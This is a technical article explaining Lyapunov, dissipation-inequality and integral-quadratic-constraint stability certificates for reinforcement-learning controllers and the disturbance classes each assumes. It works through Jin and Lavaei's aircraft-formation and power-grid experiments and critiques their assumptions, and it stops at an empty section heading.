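# Lyapunov and integral-quadratic-constraint certificates for reinforcement learning controllers, and what they assume about perturbations

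## Feedback loops, certificates and kinds of disturbance

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase that reward. The method can control robots, vehicles and parts of a power grid, often without a detailed model of them. However, good average performance does not prove stability. A neural network may fly a simulated aircraft well through ten thousand trials and lose control of it on the next, because of a starting position or a gust of wind that the earlier trials did not include.

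A stability certificate is a function, or a set of numbers, that satisfies certain inequalities. If the inequalities hold, a theorem guarantees that the controlled system settles at its target, or at least never leaves a known region. Each theorem allows some disturbances and excludes others, so two papers can both claim "robust stability" but mean protection against quite different disturbances.

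Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions in 1892. According to the Lund University lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017*, Lur'e and Postnikov asked in 1944 under what conditions a linear system stays stable in feedback with a nonlinear component. A learned policy fits this question rather well, because it is a nonlinear component that is too complicated to analyse in full but whose output an engineer can often limit.

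### The closed loop and the places where errors enter

The *plant* is the physical system without its controller. Its *state*, x, is the list of numbers, such as angles and speeds, that specify its condition at a given moment. The *policy*, π, also called the controller, is the learned map from observations to control actions. The *closed loop* is the plant and policy connected in feedback, so each action changes the state, which in turn affects the next action. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the closed loop remains unless disturbed. By convention, it is at x = 0, so x measures the deviation from the target.

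Errors can enter this loop at four places. The action that reaches the plant may differ from the one the policy computed, because an actuator is worn or because the training algorithm adds random *exploration noise* to try out new actions. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, write the action as π(y) + e, where y is the observation and e the exploration signal. An outside force such as wind may act on the plant itself. The sensor may report a slightly wrong state. Finally, the model used in the proof may differ from the real plant. Control engineers call this unknown difference *model uncertainty* and describe it only by limits on its behaviour.

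A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show how the proofs work:

x' = −x + π(x) + d, with |π(x)| ≤ k|x|.

Here x' is the rate of change of x, and d is the disturbance. Without the policy or disturbance, the state decays to zero. The policy may speed up the decay or work against it. The condition on π is a *sector bound*, which keeps the ratio of the policy's output to its input, measured from the equilibrium, between −k and k. The proof uses no other information about the policy, such as its weights or number of layers. When k < 1, any outward push from the policy is weaker than the plant's pull towards the equilibrium.

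All four kinds of error can be included in d. Errors in the action and forces on the plant add directly. A sensor error n changes the policy's output to π(x + n), which is at most k|x| + k|n| in size, so it does no more harm than an extra disturbance of size k|n|. If the plant contains a term δ(x) that the model lacks, then d = δ(x). In larger systems, the errors enter through separate channels and take more work to track.

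### Lyapunov functions and the sets they certify

Set d = 0 for the moment. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory of the closed loop. The usual picture is a ball that rolls in a bowl with friction: its energy only falls, so it must end at the bottom. In the example V(x) = x² works, because

V' = 2x(−x + π(x)) ≤ −2(1 − k)x².

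For k < 1 the right-hand side is negative at every state except zero, and x decays at least as fast as e^(−(1−k)t). The same argument covers every policy in the sector and does not require solving the equation.

A neural network rarely satisfies such a bound everywhere. Suppose someone has verified it, with k = 0.5, only for |x| ≤ 1. The *sublevel set* of V at level c consists of all states with V(x) ≤ c. At level 1 this is the interval from −1 to 1. The bound holds there, so V falls throughout the interval, and a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. A set with this property is called *forward-invariant*.

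The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to its equilibrium. It contains the certified interval and may well be larger. Suppose the policy is π(x) = 0.5x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and π(x) = 2.5x − 2 for x > 1, with π(−x) = −π(x). For x > 1, the closed loop obeys x' = 1.5x − 2, which is negative below x = 4/3 and positive above it. The region of attraction is therefore |x| < 4/3, but the certificate covers only |x| ≤ 1. A trajectory that starts at 1.4 grows without bound. We use this steep-edged policy again below as an example in which leaving the certified set does real harm.

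### Storage functions and the L2 gain

With a disturbance in the loop V can no longer fall at every moment, since a gust pushes the state outwards whatever the policy does. The weaker demand is that V should rise by no more than the disturbance supplies. A *storage function* V ≥ 0 satisfies the *dissipation inequality*

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d, x) dt for every T,

where s, the *supply rate*, measures what flows in from outside minus what the system burns off. The vocabulary comes from physics. *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* uses a capacitor as its example, with current times voltage as the supply rate and the stored electrical energy as the storage function. If there is no disturbance and the supply rate is negative away from the equilibrium, the inequality turns into Lyapunov's.

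One supply rate dominates the literature on learned controllers. Call the integral of a signal's square over all time its *energy*. The *L2 gain* is the largest ratio of output to disturbance, each measured by the square root of its energy, when the loop starts from rest. In the example, with x itself as output,

V' ≤ −2(1 − k)x² + 2|x||d| ≤ −(1 − k)x² + d²/(1 − k).

The second step applies the inequality 2ab ≤ ca² + b²/c, which holds for any positive c, and sets c = 1 − k. Integrating from rest and dropping the nonnegative term V(x(T)) gives ∫x² ≤ ∫d²/(1 − k)². The L2 gain is therefore at most 1/(1 − k). No smaller bound holds for the whole sector, because with π(x) = kx and a very slow disturbance, x settles close to d/(1 − k). As k approaches 1, the gain grows without limit because the policy cancels almost all of the plant's own damping.

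### Finite energy, limited size, or in proportion to the state

For k = 0.5 the same elementary fact with c = 1 gives V' ≤ −x² + x² + d² = d², and so

x(T)² ≤ x(0)² + ∫₀ᵀ d² dt.

If the system starts at rest, a disturbance with energy below 1 cannot drive |x| to 1, even if the sector bound holds only on |x| ≤ 1. If |x| did reach 1, the bound would have held until the first time it did, so the inequality would give |x| < 1 at that time, which is a contradiction.

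A pulse of size 10 that lasts 0.009 seconds has energy 10² × 0.009 = 0.9. It is a *finite-energy disturbance*, so the certificate covers it and guarantees that |x| stays below √0.9, or about 0.95. This pulse moves the state by only about 0.09. An opponent with the same energy can move the state much further by always pushing with a force about equal to x, so that the push strengthens as the state grows. Given enough time, this strategy brings the state arbitrarily close to the bound.

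A constant disturbance d = 0.4 has infinite energy, so the inequality gives only x(T)² ≤ 0.16T, a bound that passes 1 after 6.25 seconds and is useless from then on. A different argument uses the fact that |d| never exceeds 0.4. Then V' ≤ −x² + 0.8|x|, which is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.8, so a state starting from rest stays within 0.8 forever. A disturbance that never exceeds a fixed size but may persist indefinitely is *amplitude-bounded*.

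Neither class of disturbance contains the other, because the pulse exceeds the amplitude limit of 0.4 and the constant push eventually exceeds any finite energy limit. Raising the amplitude limit to 10 to admit the pulse would only give the bound |x| ≤ 20, which extends far beyond the interval on which anyone has checked the policy.

A disturbance outside the class can make the state diverge. With the steep-edged policy, a constant push of 0.6 drives the state to 1 in about 3.6 seconds, by which time the push's energy has reached about 1.3. The state then grows without bound. The same closed loop returns to rest after a pulse almost seventeen times as strong.

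The distinction matters for exploration noise. Jin and Lavaei assume that e has bounded energy, and they shrink the spread of the random actions during training until it is zero at deployment. The assumption holds if the noise fades fast enough, but not if its strength stays constant throughout a long training run.

The size of a *state-proportional disturbance* is bounded by a function of the current state and action, with no fixed limit of either sort, and it vanishes at the equilibrium. In the example, let |d| ≤ ε|x|. Then V' ≤ −2(0.5 − ε)x², so the state converges to zero for ε < 0.5. The L2 gain gives the same threshold: the loop has gain 2 and the disturbance feeds back at most ε times the state, so the loop is stable as long as 2ε < 1. If the sector bound holds everywhere, ε = 0.4 allows a disturbance of up to 40 at x = 100 but none at x = 0, which rules out even a constant disturbance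 of 0.001. Wind does not have this form, but model errors often do, because engineers fit the model around the equilibrium and treat it as exact there.

Real plants face several kinds of disturbance at once. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, therefore combine two requirements in one definition, in discrete time, where sums replace integrals. For every disturbance below a fixed amplitude, and every model error that satisfies given constraints, the state must stay in a chosen set, and a dissipation inequality must hold on that set. The second requirement depends on the first because an inequality checked only on a bounded set may not hold outside it.

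Sometimes a proof for one class yields a bound for another. *Input-to-state stability*, which Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, traces to work by Eduardo Sontag in 1989, means that the state stays below a term that depends on the starting state and fades with time, plus a term that grows with the largest size of the disturbance. For the example the estimate reads

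|x(t)| ≤ e^(−(1−k)t)|x(0)| + sup|d|/(1 − k).

*Input to State Stability and Related Notions* (Sontag, 2002) reviews a theorem that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a storage function V with V' ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|d|), where α and γ start at zero and increase without limit. The inequality behind the L2 gain has the same form. For k = 0.5 it is V' ≤ −0.5x² + 2d², so V falls whenever |x| > 2|d|, which again gives the bound of 0.8 for the constant push. An L2-gain certificate can therefore also cover persistent disturbances, if its output includes the whole state and we use the inequality before integrating it. If the certificate is valid only on a bounded set, the disturbance must also be small enough to keep the state inside that set.

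The inference fails when the restoring force levels off. Sontag's example is x' = −arctan x + d. The arctangent never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant push of 2 makes x grow without limit. A finite-energy disturbance cannot do this, which can be shown with V(x) = x arctan x − ½ ln(1 + x²), a slight variation on the function Sontag uses. Its derivative is V' = −arctan² x + d arctan x ≤ ½d², so V stays bounded when d has finite energy. Since V grows without limit as |x| does, x stays bounded too. Any plant that relies on a motor of limited strength to pull it back resembles this example.

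All these bounds are worst-case statements: they hold for every disturbance in the class. That includes the one an adversary would pick with full knowledge of the plant, the policy's weights and the certificate, while watching the state and planning ahead. Such an adversary gains nothing beyond the bound as long as it stays within the class. What the bound leaves out is any disturbance outside the class, and an attacker has no reason to respect a limit that nothing physical enforces. A motor's maximum torque can justify an amplitude bound. It is much harder to name a physical limit on the total energy that someone could put into the loop over a month. (Additive Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size and never stops, falls outside all three classes and calls for statements about probability.)

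### Quadratic constraints and multipliers

The proofs so far relied on inequalities chosen by hand. For an aircraft with a dozen states and a policy with several outputs nobody can guess them, so a computer has to search. Quadratic constraints make the search possible. Write p = π(x). The sector bound |p| ≤ k|x| is the same thing as

k²x² − p² ≥ 0,

which is a *quadratic constraint*: a quadratic inequality that the input and output of a component satisfy at every moment. A sector with ratios from α to β gives (p − αx)(βx − p) ≥ 0. An unknown gain in an actuator fits the same mould, and so does a single neuron's activation function.

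Suppose the aim is to show V' ≤ γ²d² − x², which implies an L2 gain of at most γ. The inequality need only hold where the constraint holds, but "only where" is awkward to compute with. It is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0, a *multiplier*, such that

V' + λ(k²x² − p²) + x² − γ²d² ≤ 0

for all values of x, p and d whatsoever. Wherever the constraint does hold, the λ term is not negative, and dropping it leaves the desired inequality. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. With V(x) = Px² the left-hand side is a quadratic form in x, p and d, with the matrix

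```
[ 1 − 2P + λk²    P     P  ]
[      P         −λ     0  ]
[      P          0    −γ² ]
```

and the whole proof comes down to the demand that this matrix have no positive eigenvalue. For k = 0.5 the values P = 2, λ = 4 and γ = 2 work. One can check them by hand, because the left-hand side collapses to −(x − 2p)² − (x − 2d)², which is never positive. The gain of 2 agrees with 1/(1 − k).

The entries of the matrix are linear in P, λ and γ², so the condition is a *linear matrix inequality*. If there are more components, such as a policy, a saturating actuator and an unknown mass, each component's constraint gets its own multiplier and the terms add up. One then searches for P and all the multipliers together by solving a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem whose constraints are linear matrix inequalities.

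If the search fails, the closed loop may still be stable, because the proof has to cover every component that satisfies the constraint, not just the one in the loop. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore object to replacing known nonlinearities with constraints, and use constraints only for parts of the plant that are unknown. Testing only the simplest members of the class is not generally enough to prove stability for all of them. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that a loop is stable for every nonlinear function in a sector if it is stable for every straight line in it. The conjecture holds for the scalar example, but it is false in general.

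### Constraints that hold only over time

Some components obey no useful limit moment by moment. Let the policy's action arrive late, so that p(t) = kx(t − h) for a delay h. At an instant when x passes through zero, p may be large, and k²x² − p² is then negative. Yet if the loop was at rest before time zero, the delayed signal has never delivered more energy than the original, and

∫₀ᵀ (k²x² − p²) dt ≥ 0 for every T.

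This is an *integral quadratic constraint*, or IQC. The general form passes the component's input and output through a linear filter Ψ and requires the integral of zᵀMz to be non-negative, where z is the filtered signal and M is a fixed symmetric matrix. The filter lets the constraint treat slow and fast signals differently. This is useful for a delay, which hardly alters a slow signal but can reverse the sign of a fast one.

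An IQC is *hard* if the integral is non-negative for every finite T, and *soft* if this is guaranteed only as T goes to infinity. A dissipation proof integrates up to time T and drops the constraint term because it is non-negative, which a hard IQC guarantees for every T. The delayed policy therefore keeps the L2 gain of 1/(1 − k) and, for k = 0.5 and a start from rest, the peak bound as well. With a soft IQC, the term may be negative at time T and become non-negative only later, and the state may exceed the bound in the meantime. For example, the integral of −x·x' from rest equals −x(T)²/2, which is negative whenever x(T) is nonzero but tends to zero if x does.

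Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, proved a stability theorem for which soft constraints suffice. It concerns a stable linear system G in feedback with a component Δ, which may be a policy, a model error or both. The theorem asks for three things:

- The loop must be *well-posed* with τΔ in place of Δ, for every τ from 0 to 1. That means the equations have a unique solution that depends only on past and present inputs, which a policy with jumps can violate.
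- The scaled component τΔ must satisfy the IQC for every such τ. The constraint now takes the form of a weight matrix Π(ω) at each frequency ω.
- For some ε > 0, the inequality [G; I]\*Π[G; I] ≤ −εI must hold at every frequency, where [G; I] stacks the frequency response of G on the identity matrix and the star denotes the conjugate transpose.

The closed loop then has a finite L2 gain. The proof scales the component by a factor τ that increases from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 there is no feedback, and the loop is stable because G is. The frequency condition gives one constant that works for all τ, so stability at one value of τ extends to an interval around it whose width does not depend on τ. The proof therefore reaches τ = 1 in a finite number of steps. In the scalar example, G is 1/(1 + iω) and the third condition becomes k²/(1 + ω²) − 1 ≤ −ε. Some positive ε satisfies this at all frequencies exactly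 when k < 1.

This theorem concerns signal energies and produces no storage function. That is a serious limitation for a learned policy whose sector bound holds only locally, because without a storage function there is no sublevel set to keep the state where that bound holds. In *Robustness Analysis of Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems with Dissipation Inequalities*, Hu, Lacerda and Seiler (2017) make the related point that the dissipation approach includes the internal state explicitly, so it handles nonzero initial conditions more directly.

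Seiler (2015), in *Stability Analysis with Dissipation Inequalities and Integral Quadratic Constraints*, worked out when the frequency-domain stability test also yields a dissipation proof. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces the test's condition at infinitely many frequencies with one linear matrix inequality in a symmetric matrix P. A dissipation proof with storage function V = xᵀPx leads to the same inequality, but it also needs a hard IQC and a nonnegative V. One can split Π into a filter Ψ and a matrix M in many ways, and the same Π may give a hard IQC under one factorisation and only a soft one under another. The frequency test also accepts any symmetric P, including one that makes V negative for some x.

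Seiler's theorem removes both obstacles for a large class of weights. If the block of Π that multiplies the component's input is positive definite at every frequency, including infinity, and the block that multiplies its output is negative definite, then Π has a J-spectral factorisation, which makes the IQC hard and forces every solution P to be positive semidefinite. The proof uses a game in which one player picks the component's input, the other picks its output, and the payoff is the integral of zᵀMz from a given filter state onwards. If the output player moves second, the value of the game limits how far the finite-time integral can fall below zero. If the input player moves second, the value is a lower bound on V. For the J-spectral factorisation, both values are zero. The scalar example meets the conditions because its two blocks are k² and −1. Its matrix inequality reduces to P² −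 2P + k² < 0, so all solutions lie between 1 − √(1 − k²) and 1 + √(1 − k²) and are therefore positive.

In dissipation form, the known part of the loop may be nonlinear or vary with time, which the frequency test does not allow. But if the IQC uses a filter with memory, V depends on the filter's state as well as the plant's, so a sublevel set of V in that larger space is not by itself a safe region for the plant.

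The general connection between soft IQCs and dissipation theory took longer to establish. *On dynamic dissipation inequalities for stability analysis* (2018) describes the link for hard IQCs as well established, but says the link for soft IQCs had until then been proven only in special cases. In *Connections between integral quadratic constraints and dissipativity*, Khong and Lanzon (2024) showed that hard IQC theory can recover a newer dissipativity approach that covers the classical soft IQC theorem and also allows plants that are unstable on their own.

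## Aircraft formation and power-grid control with limits on how steeply the policy reacts

Jin and Lavaei used dissipation proofs to certify policies that are still in training. The weights change with every update, so a proof about one network would soon be out of date. They instead treat the policy as an unknown function and limit only how steeply its actions may change with each observation. A single computation then covers every network within the limits, and the training algorithm can choose freely among them. Jin and Lavaei (2018) also point out in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Smoothness for Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* that the test does not need the learned controller's exact parameters. Earlier work with IQCs did need them, which restricted it to small networks.

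### From slopes to quadratic constraints

In the simplest version the plant is linear, x' = Ax + Bu, and the action is u = π(x) + e, where e is the exploration noise. Write π_i for the i-th action and x_j for the j-th entry of the state. The assumption on the policy is

α_ij ≤ ∂π_i/∂x_j ≤ β_ij at every state,

with a separate pair of limits for each action and each observation. (Networks with kinks need a generalised gradient in place of the derivative.)

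A Lipschitz constant l describes the policy more coarsely, because it only limits the change in the action to l times the change in the state. Jin and Lavaei give the example f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin x₂), where a is unknown but |a| ≤ 0.1. The Lipschitz constant is 1, because the sine has slope 1 at zero. This constant doesn't capture that the slope of the first output stays between −0.1 and 0.6, or that each output depends only on its own input.

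Their Lemma 3.2 turns the separate limits into quadratic constraints. Start at a state x and set its entries to zero one at a time. Let q_ij be the part of the i-th action that disappears when the j-th entry goes to zero. By the mean value theorem, q_ij is x_j times some slope between α_ij and β_ij. If π(0) = 0, it follows that

(q_ij − α_ij x_j)(β_ij x_j − q_ij) ≥ 0 and π_i(x) = Σ_j q_ij.

Each action-observation pair therefore satisfies a sector bound like the one in the scalar example and has its own multiplier λ_ij. This product is the better starting point for implementing the lemma, because the matrix printed in the paper has the opposite sign on its cross terms. The sign error makes no difference when the limits are symmetric, but with one-sided limits the printed matrix would describe a policy with all its slopes reversed.

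Separate slope limits are not always tighter than a single Lipschitz constant. If an action depends on four observations, with a slope of up to l in each, its total steepness can reach 2l, which a Lipschitz constant of l would exclude. Separate limits help where those for an observation-action pair are zero or asymmetric. An engineer who knows both kinds of limit can include them in the same program.

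### The semidefinite program and its proof

The program searches for a symmetric matrix P ≥ 0, multipliers λ_ij ≥ 0 and a number γ > 0 such that

2xᵀP(Ax + BWq + Be) + Σ λ_ij(q_ij − α_ij x_j)(β_ij x_j − q_ij) + |x|²/γ − γ|e|² < 0

for all x, q and e that are not all zero. Here q collects the q_ij in one vector, and the matrix W adds up those that belong to the same action.

For a fixed γ this is a linear matrix inequality in P and the multipliers, and Jin and Lavaei raise γ step by step until a solution appears. One could avoid that search by multiplying the inequality by γ, since the result is linear in γP, γλ_ij and γ². One must still choose the slope limits beforehand, because they multiply the λ_ij. To find the steepest policy the method can certify, one repeats the computation with larger limits until it fails.

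The proof follows the pattern of the scalar example. With V(x) = xᵀPx, the first term is V'. The sum is nonnegative for every policy within the limits, and dropping it leaves

V' ≤ γ|e|² − |x|²/γ.

Integrating from 0 to T and using V ≥ 0 gives

∫₀ᵀ |x|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |e|² dt + γV(x(0)).

The L2 gain from the exploration noise to the state is therefore at most γ. Jin and Lavaei omit the last term, which is correct if the loop starts from rest.

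The policy can change at any moment without invalidating this argument, as long as its slopes stay within the limits and π(0) = 0 throughout. An update that alters a network's biases can shift its action at the equilibrium. Until the next update, this shift acts on the plant like a constant push and counts as part of e.

A nonlinear plant has an extra term g(x), which may also vary with time. The program treats g as another unknown component and describes it by a hard IQC. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

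### What a failed search means

Jin and Lavaei also prove a partial converse, Theorem 3.13, for a *surrogate system* in which each q_ij is the output of a separate unknown component rather than part of one smooth policy. Each component must obey the sector bound with respect to x_j but may otherwise depend on the whole state. If the surrogate is stable for every choice of these components, the semidefinite program has a solution. So if the program has no solution, some choice of components destabilises the plant, but that choice need not correspond to any policy with bounded slopes.

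A lightly damped oscillator shows how large the difference can be:

x'' + 0.1x' + x = π(x), with the slope of π between −k and k.

For a fixed policy, any k below 1 is safe because the policy acts like an extra spring too weak to cancel the existing one, and the damping removes the energy. But the semidefinite program has a solution only for k below about 0.1.

The surrogate class explains the low figure. It contains a component that pushes with force k|x| in the direction the oscillator is moving. This component satisfies the sector bound at every moment, and it makes the oscillations grow once k exceeds about 0.16. The proof of Theorem 3.13 also enlarges the class from functions of the current state to operators on whole signals, which need to satisfy the sector limits only in terms of total energy. This larger class includes a reaction delayed by three-quarters of a period, which is always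 in step with the velocity and destabilises the loop at k = 0.1. For k between 0.1 and 0.16, the search fails even though no component that reacts only to the current state can destabilise the oscillator, so the theorem is exact only for the enlarged class.

Some of this caution is useful because a policy in training can change while the plant is moving. A spring whose stiffness changes at the right moments can amplify an oscillation, as a child does by pumping a swing. A proof that allows arbitrary policy updates has to rule out this kind of growth, even if no training algorithm would produce updates with that timing.

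### Four aircraft in formation

The first experiment simulates four aircraft that must settle at fixed distances from one another. Each aircraft observes only the distances to its neighbours. If z is its horizontal position, θ its angle and v its input, then

z'' = v and θ'' = (sin θ + v)/δ, with δ = 0.1.

Jin and Lavaei first add a fixed feedback rule that stabilises each aircraft's speed and angle. The formation as a whole still has an eigenvalue at zero, so they add a second linear controller that stabilises the distances. The learned policy acts on top of both.

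The certificate splits sin θ into θ, which goes into the linear part, and a remainder, sin θ − θ, whose slope lies between −1 and 0 as long as |θ| ≤ π/2. A Zames–Falb IQC, a type of constraint for functions with bounded slope, describes this remainder. The published state equations use sin θ − θ, but the equation of motion implies (sin θ − θ)/δ, which is ten times as large. With the factor 1/δ restored, the sine term vanishes when the slope of sin θ − θ is −1. The quantity δθ' − z' then stays constant for any input v, so no policy can bring every starting state to rest and the strict inequality has no solution. The reported constants therefore seem to belong to a plant with the smaller term. For the correct term, the certificate would need an angle range narrower than ±π/2.

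With only an overall Lipschitz bound, the program certifies constants up to 0.8. Setting the slopes to zero for observations that an aircraft does not receive raises the limit to 1.2. Jin and Lavaei monitored the policies during training and, where a slope had been consistently positive in recent iterations, assumed it would stay between −0.1l and l. This raised the limit to 2.5.

The scalar plant x' = −x + π(x) shows why the sign of the policy's slope matters. If the slope can lie anywhere between −l and l, the loop is stable for every such policy only if l < 1. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1l keeps the loop stable for any l below 10, because a steep reaction towards the equilibrium does not destabilize this plant.

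Training used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Two penalties discouraged abrupt changes in the action. If the network's Lipschitz constant l exceeded the certified value l° after an update, the algorithm multiplied the weights in each of the n layers by (l°/l)^(1/n). In a typical run, the learned five-layer policy reached a cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions, of 41.0, about 30 per cent below the 58.3 for the linear controller alone. The run measured ordinary performance and did not test how the formation responds to the worst disturbance that the certificate allows.

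### The New England power grid

The second experiment uses the IEEE 39-bus model of the New England grid. Each generator has a rotor angle θ_i, which obeys the *swing equation*

m_i θ_i'' + d_i θ_i' = p_i − Σ_j c_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j).

Here m_i is the generator's inertia, d_i its damping, p_i the mechanical power that the controller sets, and c_ij the strength of the electrical connection between two generators. The equation leaves out a smaller cosine term caused by line resistance. The task is to return the angles and frequencies to their normal values after a disturbance. Each generator can exchange measurements only with certain others, and a fixed controller again stabilises the grid before training begins.

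The certificate assumes that the angles of any two connected generators differ by at most π/3, or 60 degrees. Within that range, the difference between an angle and its sine has a slope between 0 and 0.5.

| | Four aircraft | 39-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Certified constant, overall Lipschitz bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Certified constant, unused observations set to zero | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Certified constant, one-sided slopes as well | 2.5 | 1.1 |
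| Cost with the existing controller | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost with the learned policy | 41.0 | 23.9 |

The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is 50%, although Jin and Lavaei describe it as a doubling. The numbers also measure slightly different things, because l limits the policy's total steepness in the first row but limits each slope separately in the second, which is a weaker constraint on the remaining slopes.

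They also trained policies for the grid without limiting steepness. These policies did slightly better at first, but after about iteration 500 they got worse, lost their earlier gains and began to destabilise the grid. Their Lipschitz constants grew without limit over the same period. Policies trained with a penalty on steepness, or with the rescaling step, kept improving and then stayed good.

This comparison is good evidence that limits on steepness help in long training runs, but weaker evidence about the certified value. Jin and Lavaei attribute the collapse partly to noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to the step size, which can ruin training even when the plant is easy to stabilise. Measuring how conservative the certified value of 1.1 is would require training policies at several higher limits and finding where the grid first becomes unstable.

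### Exploration noise that does not fade

The theorem assumes that the exploration noise has finite total energy. If the training algorithm draws independent random noise at each time step and holds it constant until the next, the expected energy is the sum of the variances multiplied by the length of a step.

- With constant variance, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps and has no limit.
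- If the variance falls as 1/t, the sum still diverges, but very slowly. With variance 1/k at step k, it reaches only about 14.4 after a million steps.
- If the variance falls as 1/t², the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The assumption holds if the noise's standard deviation declines as 1/t, but 1/√t is too slow. Jin and Lavaei do not state how fast their own noise fades. A drawback of the assumption is that noise that fades fast enough to satisfy it also makes the algorithm stop exploring sooner.

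The proof still gives useful information when the noise persists, because its inequality holds for every finite T. Dividing by T gives

(1/T)∫₀ᵀ |x|² dt ≤ γ² (1/T)∫₀ᵀ |e|² dt + γV(x(0))/T.

The left-hand side is the average power of the state. If the noise has constant variance, the root-mean-square size of the state is eventually at most γ times that of the noise. For example, if γ = 2 and the noise has a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the state's is at most 0.2 in the long run. If the variance falls as 1/t, the average power of the state goes to zero, even though the total energy of the noise is infinite. The same bounds hold if an adversary chooses e with the same average power.

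An average allows rare large excursions, however. Jin and Lavaei's result for linear plants can also exclude those if the algorithm clips the noise at some maximum size E. Let p be the largest eigenvalue of P. Since V ≤ p|x|², the inequality before integration gives

V' ≤ −V/(γp) + γE².

A loop that starts from rest therefore keeps V below γ²pE² for as long as the noise lasts. This bound needs no new computation, because P and γ come from the program that Jin and Lavaei already solve. The bound does not carry over directly to their nonlinear plants, where the constraint on g holds only after integration.

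### Angles outside the assumed range

In both experiments, the constraint on the sine holds only for angles within ±π/2 for the aircraft and ±π/3 for the grid. The proof relies on the constraint at every moment but does not show that the angles stay in range. A finite L2 gain does not guarantee that they do, because a signal with little energy can still have a tall, narrow peak.

A single generator connected to a strong grid shows what can go wrong:

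mθ'' + dθ' + c sin θ + κθ = e,

where κθ is the controller's pull towards the normal angle. If κ is less than about 0.217c, the generator has a second stable resting point between 257 and 360 degrees. A strong enough push of finite energy can carry it there. It then stays at that angle for good, so its deviation from the normal angle has infinite energy. No finite L2 gain can hold for all finite-energy disturbances in such a plant, whatever the semidefinite program returns for angles below 60 degrees.

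The gap can be closed for disturbances of limited energy. Replace each sine outside its range by a straight line, chosen so that the slope limits hold for all angles. The theorem covers this modified plant in full, and its storage function satisfies

V(T) ≤ V(0) + γ∫₀ᵀ |e|² dt.

Suppose every state with V ≤ v₀ has all its angle differences within the range. If V(0) plus γ times the energy of the disturbance stays below v₀, the modified plant never leaves the range. The modified plant is identical to the real plant inside the range, so the real plant never leaves it either. v₀ is easy to compute because the largest angle difference on the set V ≤ v₀ follows from the inverse of P. Jin and Lavaei do not take this step, so they give no set of starting states or energy limit for which their constants are valid.

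Noise of constant variance would exceed any such limit after enough time, and if it is Gaussian, some run of draws will eventually push an angle out of range.

### One-sided slopes taken from training data

The largest constants, 2.5 and 1.1, depend on slope limits that Jin and Lavaei observed in training and then assumed. On the grid, many slopes stayed between −0.1 and 1, or between −1 and 0.1, throughout training. But these measurements cover only the states that the training runs visited, while the theorem requires the limits to hold at every state the closed loop might reach.

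The steep-edged policy from the scalar example shows the risk. If training never took the state outside |x| ≤ 1, the data would fit limits of −5 and 0.5, and the program would certify the loop as stable from every starting state, including those from which it diverges.

The rescaling step does not remove the risk, because it limits the network's overall steepness but leaves the signs of the slopes free. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the observed signs are used to justify a larger limit on steepness, and the larger limit allows policies that differ from the ones observed. An engineer could resolve this by freezing the policy after training and bounding its slopes over the whole relevant set of states. The certificate would then apply to deployment but not to training.

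Another solution is to build the sign of the slope into the network. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a power grid. Each generator's output is a function of one internal variable of the controller, and the network that represents this function is strictly increasing whatever its weights. The paper shows that the closed loop then behaves like an optimisation algorithm that finds the lowest-cost way to restore the normal frequency. After a step change in the load, the grid converges to that solution from every starting state. The theorem requires the slopes to be positive and bounded but sets no numerical limit on them.

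The result also covers a constant load change, which Jin and Lavaei's finite-energy assumption excludes. But Yu and colleagues use a linear version of the swing equation, with angle differences in place of their sines. Their proof therefore does not have to show that the angles stay in range, but the model is accurate only for small angles.

### Plants that are already stable

Jin and Lavaei's theorems require the linear part of the plant to be stable without the learned policy. When the limits allow slopes of zero, as in both experiments, no method could avoid this requirement, because the certified class then includes a policy that does nothing. If the limits exclude zero, a certificate could in principle cover an unstable plant. For example, any policy with slopes between −3 and −2 stabilises x' = x + π(x). But the training algorithm would have to keep the policy within those limits from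 the first update, when the network is still close to random.

Jin and Lavaei instead recommend designing a stabilising controller first and then using reinforcement learning to improve its performance. This is reasonable for aircraft and power grids, which already have such controllers. But the learned policy is then only a correction to an existing design, and someone must know the plant well enough to produce that design.

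A stable plant that strongly amplifies its inputs may still leave little room for learning. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, tested a simpler condition, the *small-gain theorem*, which requires the L2 gain of the policy times that of the plant to be below 1. They enforced it by rescaling every layer of the network. The method cannot handle their inverted pendulum, because its linear model is unstable in the upright position and has no finite gain. Their other example, a linear model of a NASA research aircraft, has a gain of 30.8, so the policy's gain must stay below about 0.032. They gave each of the network's three weight matrices a norm of 0.31, for a product of about 0.030, and the resulting policy performed poorly.

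Takase and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost performance by removing the limit on the last layer, whose norm then rose to 24. The small-gain theorem no longer applied to this network, so they had to examine its individual neurons after training. The resulting certificate was valid only in a region around the equilibrium.

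## Pendulum and vehicle controllers certified neuron by neuron

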